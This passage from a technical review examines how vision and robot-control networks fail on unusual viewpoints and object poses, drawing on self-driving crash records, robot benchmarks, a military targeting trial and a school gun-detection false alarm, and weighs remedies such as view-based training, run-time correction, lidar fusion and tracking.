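Waymo, however, claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats. If the company's figure is right, its cars have serious crashes from all causes at a twentieth of the human rate. That limits how much harm unusual views can be causing, but only for Waymo's cars on the roads where they operate. The limit doesn't apply to a privately owned car with a camera and a supervising driver.

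Below that ceiling, the rate doesn't show how many crashes involved unusual views. Suppose Waymo's cars had five serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. Anywhere from none to all five could have involved an object in a strange pose.

Automatic braking for pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads, according to earlier IIHS research reported in Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025). If, hypothetically, a third of the crashes happened on dark roads, the systems would have to prevent about 40% of the others to reach 27% overall. The overall figure therefore greatly overstates the benefit on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

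Incident reports have the opposite weakness, since they describe individual failures in detail but leave out the successes. Rearranging the earlier risk formula gives the share of unusual views that the network misses:

m = F / (N × p × s)

An incident report counts toward F, the number of dangerous failures. It doesn't give N × p, the number of times cars encountered the unusual view, or s, the share of misses that no other safeguard caught.

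The failure rate behind Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents depends on how many closed lanes its cars met in that period. The rate would be 10% if they met 110 and 0.1% if they met 11,000. A fleet of 4,488 cars over 40 days makes about 180,000 car-days, or one incident for every 16,000 car-days, but this doesn't give the failure rate per closed lane because many of those cars may never have come near one.

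The Tempe record has the same gap. Uber's cars met other people crossing the road during some 50,000 trips along the route, but the NTSB did not report how many they handled correctly. Many errors also never enter public records. If the woman had crossed a few seconds earlier, the software might have produced the same series of wrong labels, but the car would have passed behind her and no investigator would have looked at the data.

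Reports can also make unusual views seem more important than they are. A pickup that two robotaxis hit within minutes attracts attention, while an ordinary rear-end collision may not. Even an accurate list of strange accidents would therefore be little help in estimating what share of all accidents are strange.

The NTSB listed the lack of good exposure data, meaning records of how much and where people use automated systems, among the safety issues at Williston. For unusual views, companies would also have to count every encounter with, for example, an overturned vehicle, including those in which nothing went wrong. To be 95% confident that its cars missed fewer than 1% of overturned vehicles, a company would need 299 encounters without a miss, by the same calculation as for a random search. If one vehicle in 10,000 were overturned (again an invented rate), its cars would have to pass about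 three million vehicles to have that many encounters.

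## What failures have been seen in other safety-critical systems?

Outside road traffic, the most detailed measurements come from robot arms, nearly all simulated. The evidence from defence and security is an official's account of one trial and an investigation of one false alarm in a working system. In both cases, several things besides the view may have caused the error.

### Turned objects in simulated robot tasks

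Many experimental robot arms now run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. At each step it outputs seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing it. It doesn't produce a separate list of detected objects that other software could check, so a mistake about where an object is can lead directly to a wrong movement.

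*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested four such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks like putting a bowl on a plate. LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks, and each task is normally attempted 50 times. The team rotated important objects to any combination of yaw, pitch and roll, first at random and then using an evolutionary search for the most damaging orientations.

The search needed a measure of damage that also worked when the robot still succeeded:

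L = −[cos(a₁, b₁) + cos(a₂, b₂) + …] + λ × fail

Here a₁ is the robot's first movement with the object in its normal pose, and b₁ is its first movement with the object turned. The cosine is 1 if the two movements point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. The last term adds a large number λ if the task fails, because a robot can move unusually and still complete it.

| Average failure rate | Normal pose | Random orientation | Worst orientation found |
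|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% | 88.0% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35.0% | 86.0% |

On the long tasks, which combine several steps, OpenVLA's failure rate rose from 46.3% with the objects in their normal poses to 98.0%. The increase was larger for π0.5, from 8.0% to 84.0%.

The worst orientations seem to be a small part of all possible ones. On the tasks that test spatial layout, π0.5 failed 98.0% of the time within the range of orientations the search found. Widening that range tenfold lowered the failure rate to 18.0%, the same as for random orientations. Even the rate for random orientations overstates the everyday risk, because most objects on a table are upright.

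Turning objects did more harm than the study's other two changes, moving a light and placing ordinary pictures, such as barcodes, on the table. The worst lighting raised π0.5's failure rate only to 12.0%, and the worst picture position raised it to 46.0%.

#### Harder to see, or harder to do?

Turning an object over can change a robot's task, but it doesn't change a classifier's, because an overturned bus is still a bus. A two-fingered gripper can hold an upright bowl by its rim, but an upside-down bowl has only a smooth dome to grip, and nothing can go into it until someone turns it over. A robot that saw the bowl perfectly could still fail. Because the search rewards any failure, it may even favour poses that make the task impossible.

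Liu and colleagues compared normal, random and worst orientations, so their failure rates combine errors in perceiving objects with difficulty grasping them. One could separate the two by giving the same rotated objects to a planning program that reads their exact positions from the simulator, and counting only the tasks the program can complete.

Two of the team's results suggest that physical difficulty does not fully explain the failures. Retraining π0.5 on the damaging poses lowered its worst-case failure rate, so those poses cannot all have made the task impossible. In one example the team traced in detail, the arm went through the whole sequence of movements but put the object down in the wrong place.

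The team also tested the changes on a real arm with two cameras, using tasks of the form "put A into B". Turned objects caused failures there too, and under the three kinds of change the arm often moved jerkily or swung back and forth. Such movements could injure people nearby. The failure rates in the table all come from simulation.

### Camera position compared with other changes

Objects can also stay where they are while the camera moves. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven factors one at a time in the LIBERO tasks and tested ten models, several of them versions of OpenVLA. Averaging their results over the ten models gives the following order:

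| What changed | Average loss of success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 |
| Starting position of the arm | 60 |
| Noise and blur in the image | 40 |
| Layout of the objects | 30 |
| Lighting | 30 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 |
| Background textures | 23 |

The models differed greatly. The camera changes cost UniVLA 90.9 points but cost π0-fast, the least affected model, only 19.1.

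Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair for some of them. They rotated the camera in place by 2 to 10 degrees, but they also moved it up to twice as far away and shifted it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. A knock may turn a camera by a few degrees, but it will seldom move it that far. The order of the factors in the table also depends on how much the team varied each one, since a 10-degree turn and a change of wallpaper have no common scale.

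Changing the arm's starting position changes the view from a wrist-mounted camera, but that is not the main reason performance drops. OpenVLA uses only a fixed camera and still lost 72.4 points.

A wrist camera helped a great deal when the fixed camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT, which uses both cameras, succeeded in 59.7% of attempts after the move, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. Before the move, each version had succeeded in more than 95% of attempts. The wrist camera worked as a safeguard because its own view stayed the same in this test. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's image with a black one, three models still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts.

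#### Memorised movements

Some of these failures may have little to do with recognising objects. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely affected five of the ten models, but moving the target object lowered success substantially. When the team changed some instructions, for instance from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero and the models tended to carry out the original task.

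Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where to reach more than which object to reach for. Better recognition alone would not fix this, because a robot using such a model would miss an object that had rolled a few centimetres away even if its vision network identified it correctly.

#### Two changes at once

Abbas and Deny found that multiplying a classifier's accuracies under two separate changes gave a good prediction of its accuracy under both. Fei and colleagues tested a similar rule on OpenVLA-OFT by combining six kinds of change in pairs, with 2,000 attempts for each condition. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If the effects are independent, then

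s₁₁ = s₁₀ × s₀₁ / s₀₀

Dividing by s₀₀ prevents the robot's ordinary failures from counting twice. To use invented figures, if a robot succeeds 90% of the time normally and 60% of the time under either change alone, the rule predicts 40% under both together.

The team calculated the covariance between the two changes among successful attempts, which is negative exactly when s₁₁ falls below this prediction. It was consistently negative, so the changes did more harm together than predicted. One possible reason is that a robot acts over many steps, and a small early error can make the next step harder. A robot that passes separate tests for a shifted camera and poor light may therefore do worse than expected when both occur together.

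### A second benchmark, partly checked on a real arm

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 kinds of change across 28 simulated tasks for robots with one or two arms. It compared π0.5 with ACT, a smaller model trained only on these tasks.

Random starting poses lowered π0.5's success by 12.9% on one-armed tasks and 51.4% on two-armed tasks, and ACT's by 21.8% and 40.9%. The 11 visual changes, mostly to colour and texture but also to camera pose, lowered success by an average of 8% to 10% for π0.5 and about 29% for ACT. Morgan and colleagues suspect that π0.5 benefited from its larger vision network and its pre-training on web images.

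Even without any changes, however, π0.5 completed only 21.2% of attempts with one arm and 12.6% with two. ACT completed 29.2% and 44.5%. These rates are too low for practical use, so the results are more useful for comparing the effects of different kinds of change than for predicting how often a working robot would fail.

Enlarging the object often made a task easier. A bigger banana, for example, is easier to scoop up. This is the same complication as with the upside-down bowl, but here the physical change helps the robot.

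Morgan and colleagues also checked the simulation against a real arm. They trained ACT on five one-armed tasks and made 20 attempts at each task under each of seven conditions. The line that best fits the success rates, in per cent, is

simulated rate = 0.86 × real rate + 15.1

A real success rate of 40% corresponds to a simulated rate of about 50%, so the simulation was somewhat optimistic. It reproduced the relative effect of each change better, to within 12.3 percentage points on average. On the real arm, the team varied colour, lighting, object size and the instruction, but did not move the camera or randomise the objects' poses, so the check does not directly support the simulated results for those two changes.

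### Some camera failures are easy to correct

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, found that the π0.5 model succeeded in 48.5% of simulated attempts from new camera positions, compared with at least 93.5% under changes of light, texture or image noise. They suspected that the part of the model that plans movements still worked but was receiving distorted information from the vision network.

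To test this, they froze the whole model and adjusted only the 2,048 features that describe each patch of the image:

new feature = (1 + γ) × old feature + β

Suppose a feature ranges from 0 to 1 when the camera is in its usual place, but from 0.2 to 0.7 after the camera moves. Setting γ to 1 and β to −0.4 restores the original range. Each feature has its own γ and β, so there are 4,096 adjustable numbers.

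Training these numbers on one human demonstration of each task gave a success rate of 87.1%. Adjusting 4.7 million numbers inside the vision network raised it to 90.8%, slightly more than the 90.3% from adjusting 467 million throughout the model. Much of the information the robot needed must therefore have survived the change of view, but in a form the rest of the model could not use.

Another small adjustment, adding about 131,000 trainable numbers as extra inputs, lowered the model's average success across four kinds of visual change from 83.6% to 75.1%.

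This correction would suit a factory that has moved a camera and can record a new demonstration of each task, but it would be little help to a robot that unexpectedly comes across a fallen object. The study did not test turned objects. Li and colleagues also tried the larger adjustment on a real robot arm, using one new camera position and five tasks, such as stacking blocks and closing a microwave door. They report consistent success but give no success rates.

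Training on many views in advance requires no new demonstration, but it also has limits. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied runs, which raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% from unfamiliar arm positions. When Li and colleagues tested a version trained on this data with a different set of camera positions, it succeeded in 65.2% of attempts overall and 42.1% at the largest shifts.

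### A target recogniser that was confidently wrong

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above, it was correct about 25% of the time.

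The steeper angle may have caused the drop, but the sensor and the number of missiles also changed. Testing the effect of angle alone would require images of the same missiles from the same sensor at several angles. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that programs become brittle when too much of their training data comes from one vantage point. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead images of a weapon but very few from other directions, and they can't send someone to photograph a foreign missile launcher from the side.

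If such a program reports a missile where there is none, a strike could kill civilians. If it misses a real one, the enemy can still launch it. Simpson did not break the errors down into false alarms and misses.

The program's 90% confidence worried him more. A human reviewer would expect about 10 errors in 100 answers with that score, but at the accuracy in this test there would be about 75. A reviewer who can study the original image may catch many of them, but one who has little time and checks only the low-scoring answers would catch few.

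This was only a trial. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson had described feeding it data from a second sensor. Human review is often the main safeguard for systems in use. All the Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times said a human operator always makes the final decision to strike.

### A crisp packet mistaken for a gun

The school case involved Omnilert, a deployed program that searches the school system's camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025, it sent an alert about a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only a crisp packet (Griffin, 2025).

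Pose may have contributed to the error. Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the alert came from the student's hand movement, "including its position and angle", and not from the packet alone, according to The Baltimore Banner. The student was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. He told a local television station that he held the packet with "two hands and one finger out", CNN reported. A company spokesperson instead said that the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image had made it look like a gun.

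These explanations are compatible, and none isolates the effect of the hand's pose. That would require filming the same packet in the same light with the hand at different angles. The inspector general also investigated claims of racial bias and found no evidence of it, but the student's grandfather still believes race played a part, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

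Human reviewers caught the mistake almost at once. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows how the police came anyway:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | safety staff and a police facilitator review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | the principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
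| 7:23 p.m. | the first officer arrives |

The alert had gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it on a phone, watched the video and enlarged the image, but did not notice the cancellation. The reviewers could cancel an alert, but they couldn't make sure that everyone who had seen it also saw the cancellation. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages.

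In this case, a false alarm led armed police to confront a child, who later needed therapy. A miss could let someone carry a gun into a school, so the operators have a reason to accept many false alarms. The school system has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police.

A very low error rate can still produce alerts on this scale. Suppose each of the system's 9,500 cameras records 500 sightings of people a day (an invented figure), or 4.75 million in all. If the software mistakes a harmless object for a gun in one sighting out of a million, perhaps because of an unusual hand angle, it will send nearly five false alerts a day, or about 850 in a 180-day school year. Reviewing the alerts can't show how many guns the software missed, because a missed gun produces no alert.

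## What reduces the failures?

Training on more views is the best-supported remedy. It greatly reduces errors on rendered objects, but the gains on real photographs have been much smaller. Correcting the view at run time fixes some errors but takes far too long for a moving car. Lidar can detect an object without recognising it, so it can catch failures that a second camera network would share. The system still has to respond sensibly to an object it can't identify, and stopping is not always safe.

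### Retraining on the failed poses

Alcorn and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, adding misclassified poses to the training set. They added 1,300 such poses of each of their 30 objects to ImageNet, with a new label for each object. They trained AlexNet on the enlarged set, then tested it on random poses of the same 30 objects and of seven new objects of the same kinds.

| Random poses misclassified (median) | Before | After |
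|---|---|---|
| 30 objects used in training | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Seven new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |

The network had memorised the objects, not just its training pictures, because it got most of the test images right even though they showed each object in a million random poses. A network can learn to recognise a particular fire engine from every side by its ladder, colours and markings without learning what fire engines have in common. This does little to help it recognise a different fire engine that has tipped over.

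Even the 10.8% accuracy on new objects may overstate how well the network learned to recognize them. All the added pictures had a plain grey background, and Alcorn and colleagues suspected that the network used it to tell the 30 new classes from the other 1,000. A network that learned only this, and then guessed among the 30, would be right about 3.3% of the time. Alcorn and colleagues thought that many more 3D objects might help, but no large, high-quality collection was publicly available.

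### Searching for bad views during training

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* describes a method called VIAT, which trained on more objects and chose their views more carefully. The team rendered 1,000 objects, ten from each of 100 ImageNet categories, and kept one from each category for testing. VIAT then adjusts the network's weights W to minimise

sum over objects of max over p of [average of L(f_W(R(v)), y) over p + λ × H(p)]

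VIAT's inner part searches, as ViewFool does, for a distribution of viewpoints that tend to cause errors. Its outer part trains the network on images from viewpoints sampled from that distribution. The search looks for up to 15 regions of such viewpoints per object, so that training doesn't cover only one.

To save time, the team updated only one object per category in each round and shared the damaging viewpoints among objects of the same category. This works because, for example, networks tend to fail on different sofas from similar directions. The training mix had 32 ordinary photographs for each damaging view.

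| Extra training views | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, damaging views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, damaging views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Usual views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| Damaging views (VIAT) | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

The damaging views in the table show objects that the networks had not trained on, so VIAT's benefit carried over to new objects, unlike that of Alcorn's retraining. VIAT also barely reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. But much of the gain came simply from having more views. Random views alone produced about half of the improvement in ResNet-50 and 70% of the improvement in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

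VIAT's gains nearly disappeared on real pictures. ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 35.92% to 37.39%. On videos of five kinds of everyday object, it rose by an average of 2.3 points, ranging from 0.5 for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. Smaller gains are to be expected on these pictures because nobody had searched them for the worst views. That explanation is weaker for ObjectNet, where the original network was wrong nearly two thirds of the time. Part of what a network learns from VIAT may apply only to rendered objects, and VIAT can't help much with ObjectNet's framing problems.

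### Adapting large vision-language models

*Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) estimates that VIAT takes about 400 GPU hours for ResNet-50 and 1,000 objects. Large vision-language models would need far more, so the team developed a method that uses less computation because it doesn't search for new views. It uses 4.6 million captioned images, either existing or pre-rendered, of about 95,000 objects. The captioning program sometimes misidentified objects seen from unusual angles, such as calling a couch a bed, so the team gave it the correct category in advance.

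For each object, the method calculates a weighted average c of the network's descriptions of all the views. It then finds the five views whose descriptions z lie furthest from c and pulls them closer by minimising

L = L_text + λ × sum of d(z, c) over those five views

L_text keeps pictures matched to their captions, and d is a distance that ignores small differences. The method adjusts only 6.6 million of the 149 million parameters in a mid-sized OpenCLIP model. The table shows the effect on that model and on MetaCLIP, which is larger and stronger.

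| Test | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, before and after | MetaCLIP ViT-L/14, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+, rendered damaging views | 44.2% → 61.7% | 66.4% → 75.4% |
| ImageNet-V, rendered damaging views | 58.1% → 65.4% | 77.3% → 79.3% |
| OOD-CV, photographs of unusual poses | 48.5% → 56.9% | 58.9% → 57.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 70.1% → 71.9% | 79.1% → 77.7% |
| Sketches | 56.0% → 50.5% | 68.9% → 64.4% |
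| Art, toys and other renditions | 64.9% → 57.0% | 81.8% → 77.0% |

OpenCLIP improved on every viewpoint test but lost five to eight points on sketches and renditions. MetaCLIP improved on rendered views but got slightly worse on photographs of unusual poses. The method may therefore add little to a model that was already well trained.

Both models gain the most on ImageNet-V+, but this gain is also the least trustworthy. The test shows 1,000 synthetic objects from the same 100 categories as the VIAT training objects, which were included in Omniview-Tuning's training data. Some of the test objects were therefore probably in the training set, so a model could benefit from memorising them, as Alcorn's network did.

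Ruan and colleagues also put an adapted CLIP model inside LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words. The 13-billion-parameter version named the right object in 26.4% of its descriptions of ImageNet-V+ pictures, up from 21.2%. On real photographs of unusual poses, the figure fell slightly, from 48.6% to 48.2%. Two versions of CLIP trained against pixel attacks reached only 8.4% and 12.1% on ImageNet-V+, which is further evidence that this defence does not help with changes in viewpoint and may do harm.

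VIAT and the rendered part of Omniview-Tuning's data show upright objects from the upper half of the sphere around them. These views include a lorry's roof but never its underside, which may be all that a car's camera captures after the lorry tips over.

### Retraining a robot

Liu and colleagues retrained the π0.5 robot model on the object orientations their search had found most damaging. Its failure rate in the worst orientations fell from 85.8% to 56.8%, while its failure rate in normal conditions rose only from 4.0% to 5.0%. The same approach reduced failures in the worst lighting from 12.3% to 6.3%, and failures caused by badly placed pictures on the table from 45.5% to 24.3%.

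This is a useful gain for a small loss, but the retrained robot still failed more often in the worst orientations than the original did in random ones (35.0%). Some of those orientations may make an object impossible to grasp. The tests again used the simulated LIBERO tasks, so they don't show whether the robot would handle unfamiliar objects better.

### Learning from several views at once

Multi-view pre-training changes the task a network learns from, whereas the remedies so far give an existing network more pictures. It needs several pictures of the same scene but no labels. *MuM* (2025) hides patches in a set of such pictures and trains a network to fill them in. A patch hidden in one picture may be visible in another, so the network can fill in patches better if it learns how the views fit together. This network did better than DINOv3 at matching points between pictures and estimating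 camera positions, although it used substantially less data and computing.

*MV-JEPA* (2026) adapts a pretrained video network. The network learns to predict its own internal representation of an unseen view of an object from several other views. Training alternates between this task and the network's original single-view task, which should help it keep its existing skills.

Robots and many cars also measure depth, but most general-purpose vision networks can't use it. *DINOCULAR* (Almukhamedov, Azirar and Blum, 2026) adds depth as an input. It uses known 3D positions to find patches in two pictures that show the same part of an object, then trains the network to describe both patches alike. For views 90 to 120 degrees apart, this step raised the share of points the network matched correctly from 15.6% to 25.3% with the same training pictures and network design, but the network still got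 about three quarters of the points wrong.

Some of the evidence for this approach is strong. VGGT, which learned from many views of each scene, told 3D shapes apart as well as people did, and Bonnen and colleagues found that its internal signals also predicted which comparisons took people longest. But matching shapes or points is a different task from naming an overturned bus, and none of these results tests naming. Another option is to store more labelled examples to compare with new pictures, but in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* this mainly helped the weaker networks, while the stronger ones gained progressively less.

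### Correcting the view at run time

Another option is to leave the network alone and give it an easier picture. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, do this with a system called FOCAL. It takes one picture of an object, uses a generator called TRELLIS to build a 3D model from it, and renders the model from up to 60 directions. It then gives each view a score, called its energy, and passes the view with the lowest energy to the classifier:

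energy = γ₁ × (mean − 0.5 × max) + γ₂ × D

The mean and maximum come from CLIP's scores for how well the view matches each possible label. If the mean is 0.10 and the best match is 0.30, the first bracket is −0.05. A view with the same mean and a best match of 0.20 gets 0, so FOCAL ranks the first view higher because a single label stands out. D measures how typical the view looks in general. FOCAL adds noise to the view and uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to identify the noise. The generator makes smaller errors on images like those it was trained on. γ₁ and γ₂ set the weight of each part.

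On synthetic objects seen from the direction that the classifier found hardest, FOCAL raised accuracy from 12.0% to 62.0%. It somewhat lowered accuracy on good views. Singhal and colleagues also tested it on frames from real videos, and included two simpler corrections for comparison:

| Accuracy on selected video frames | Correct label scored below 0.3 | Correct label scored below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
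| Original frame | 5.7% | 28.5% |
| Flat picture rotated at random | 38.8% | 46.6% |
| TRELLIS model from one fixed direction | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| FOCAL | 49.5% | 55.3% |

In the first column, FOCAL gained nearly 44 points, but rotating the flat picture by a random angle alone gained 33 (third row from the bottom). Almost any change to the picture was likely to help, because the team had picked frames where the classifier gave the correct label a low score. FOCAL's method of choosing a view gained 3.6 points more than always using the same view.

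The frames were also easier in one respect than many road scenes, because the team kept only those that showed a single sharp object, entirely inside the frame, with an accurate outline. About one frame in seven passed this check, which would have excluded a lorry half hidden behind a barrier.

#### What the correction costs

FOCAL took an average of 13.3 seconds to correct one 3D view on a workstation graphics card. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 185 metres in that time. Building the 3D model took nearly half of the 13.3 seconds. Running the steps in parallel would help, but the system would still have to cut the delay several hundredfold to keep up with a camera that takes 30 frames a second.

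Rotating a flat picture upright is much quicker, taking about half a second for eight candidate angles. But FOCAL sometimes turns a picture that is already upright, which reduces accuracy. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy on randomly oriented ImageNet pictures from 49.0% to 62.4%, but lowered it on upright ones from 73.3% to 64.4%. FOCAL would therefore improve overall accuracy only if at least 40% of the pictures were randomly oriented. For CLIP, which lost less accuracy on upright pictures, the threshold is about 22%. Few road cameras produce anywhere near that share of randomly oriented pictures.

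TRELLIS must also generate the parts of an object that the original image does not show. If it gives an overturned tanker the side panels of an ordinary lorry, the corrected view may look typical but still be misclassified. A car's perception system that turns the image of an overturned bus upright must record the bus's original orientation, because an overturned bus cannot drive.

### Built-in rotation symmetry

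Engineers can build equivariance into a network, so that it doesn't have to learn from examples how its output should change when its input turns. *Equivariant Volumetric Grasping* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a robot that picks objects off a table. If the robot's 3D map of the scene turns by 90 degrees about the vertical axis, the network's proposed grasp turns by exactly 90 degrees too.

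Song and colleagues' network projects the map onto three planes, one seen from above and two from the sides. A quarter turn of the map rotates the top plane by 90 degrees, swaps the two side planes, and mirrors one of them. They designed the layers to respect these changes, so a grasp that the robot learns for a box facing north also works for a box facing east, without new examples. In their tests, the symmetric networks generally did better than the ordinary versions.

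The guarantee covers only quarter turns. The network has to learn from data how to handle the angles in between and objects that have tipped over. Song and colleagues chose this limit because gravity leaves most objects standing or lying flat, and because networks with full 3D symmetry are slow. One system with full symmetry proposes 17 grasps a second and another 0.6, while a fast ordinary network can predict more than 100,000.

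Hidden surfaces are a more basic limit, because the guarantee only covers an input and an exactly rotated copy of it. Turning an object produces such a copy if the robot has scanned the object from all sides. But if one fixed camera looks at a mug and someone turns the mug, the handle may disappear and a different part of the wall comes into sight, so the guarantee does not apply.

No network design can fully make up for what a view hides. A mug with its handle hidden can look exactly like a cup without one, and a network that receives identical images must give identical outputs. It can only rely on its training data to estimate which object is more likely, or use another view. For the same reason, a classifier whose output is unaffected by rotating the image will recognise an upside-down photograph of a bus as well as an upright one, but it is not guaranteed to recognise the bus photographed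 from below.

### Lidar, and how to combine it with cameras

A lidar measures the time t that a laser pulse takes to come back. At the speed of light c, the distance is

distance = c × t / 2

A lidar pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has hit something 30 metres away. Software can estimate the road surface from the lowest points, divide the space above it into cells and mark a cell as occupied when several points fall inside it. An overturned lorry fills cells just as an upright one does, so the software can detect an obstacle two metres high in the car's lane without recognising what it is.

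The points thin out with distance. If neighbouring pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, they land 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres and 35 centimetres at 100 metres, so a chain or a tyre may return very few points. The software also has to filter out harmless things that reflect light, such as exhaust steam and spray. If it uses a trained network for this, the network may filter out an unfamiliar shape as well. Occupied cells also don't show where an object will go next, which was the difficulty with the towed pickup.

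How much a second sensor helps depends on the rule for combining the two. Suppose a camera network misses 30% of overturned vehicles and a lidar misses 2% (both figures invented):

| Rule | Overturned vehicles missed, if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.6% |
| Brake only if both report it | 31.4% |

The second rule makes the car worse at this task than either sensor alone would. Engineers have still used it, as in the Tesla at Williston, because it prevents most false alarms. The first rule combines the false alarms of both sensors. The sensors' errors may also not be independent. If the camera misses every vehicle that the lidar misses, the first rule misses 2% of vehicles instead of 0.6%.

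### Tracking across frames

A tracker predicts where each object should be in the next frame, looks for a detection near that place and corrects its estimate:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the sensor is more reliable. If the tracker predicts a car at 40 metres, the lidar measures 41 and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 40.3 metres. If no detection matches, the tracker can keep the prediction for a few frames before dropping the object, which is enough to cover occasional missed detections.

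Tracking works best when the detector first identifies the object correctly. If a van rolls over in front of the car, the tracker already has its position, size and label, and can keep them through the frames in which the classifier fails. If the van was already on its side when it came into view, the tracker has no such history, and it never starts if the detector misses the van in every frame. The software must also keep an object's past positions when its label changes, which Uber's software failed to do in the Tempe crash.

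#### Objects shaped to fool the sensors

An attacker can cause errors that persist across frames and affect both camera and lidar. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) found that a specially shaped object on a car's roof hid the whole car from lidar detectors 80% of the time. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reported objects that evaded combined camera and lidar systems in more than 90% of cases. In simulation, a car running industry-grade driving software hit these objects every time.

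These results show that two kinds of sensor do not necessarily fail independently. They come from deliberate attacks on the networks of their time, so they do not measure how often perception fails on ordinary overturned vehicles or in current systems. Both attacks worked against trained networks, but a plain check for occupied space might still have detected something, at least when the object was large.

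### Recognising an unfamiliar view

If a network can't be right about every view, it could at least warn the rest of the system when it is unsure. The confidence score looks like a natural warning, but the way a classifier calculates it makes it unreliable. The network first gives each label i a raw score z, then converts the raw scores into numbers that add up to 1:

confidence for label i = exp(zᵢ) / sum of exp(z) over all labels

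A label's confidence depends only on the differences between the raw scores. With three labels, a clear picture of a bus might give raw scores of 10, 5 and 5, while a strange view that matches no label well might give 2, −3 and −3. The best label gets a confidence of 0.987 in both cases. Confidence therefore measures only how far the best label is ahead of the others, so it can be high even when no label fits.

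A confidence threshold can work badly, as Alcorn's retrained network shows. On new objects, the network gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.7 in 33.3% of random poses, and a right answer at any confidence in only 10.8%. If a car acted only on answers with confidence above 0.7, at least about three quarters of those answers would be wrong.

FOCAL's energy uses raw scores because they keep some of the information that the conversion discards. In a preliminary test, Singhal and colleagues compared the energy of a 2D image with that of copies rotated 90 degrees each way, and could tell whether the original was upright with 95% accuracy. They suggest running the slow correction only when a quick check like this finds a problem.

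For a car, however, 95% is far too low. Suppose one view in 10,000 is unusual and the check is wrong 5% of the time on both unusual and ordinary views. Out of 10,000 views, it would probably flag the unusual one, along with about 500 ordinary ones. A car that braked at every warning would be undriveable, and raising the threshold to prevent this would lose many of the real warnings.

### When slowing or stopping is unsafe

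The right response to a warning depends on what a false one would cost. Let q be the chance that there really is an obstacle, C the harm of hitting it and B the harm of an unnecessary stop. Braking is the better choice when q × C is greater than (1 − q) × B, which means when

q > B / (B + C)

If a collision would be 50 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should brake once q exceeds about 2%. On a crowded motorway, where a needless stop might cause a crash, the ratio might be only 5 to 1, which would raise the threshold to about 17%. These ratios are invented, but they show why one threshold can't suit both a quiet street and a motorway.

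Braking hard can cause a rear-end collision. If two cars are travelling 20 metres apart at 108 kilometres an hour, and the front car brakes as hard as it can, a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react will cover 45 metres before starting to slow, and will hit the front car even with equally good brakes. If the front car instead slows gently, by one metre per second each second, the gap shrinks by only about a metre in that time. Easing off early is therefore often safer than waiting and then braking hard, and it gives the sensors time to capture more frames.

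Sometimes even a gentle stop is wrong. A car should not stop on a railway crossing or in a tunnel filling with smoke, and one that stops in front of a fire station may delay an ambulance. A hovering drone uses up its battery. A robot arm that freezes may keep holding something heavy over a person's hand.

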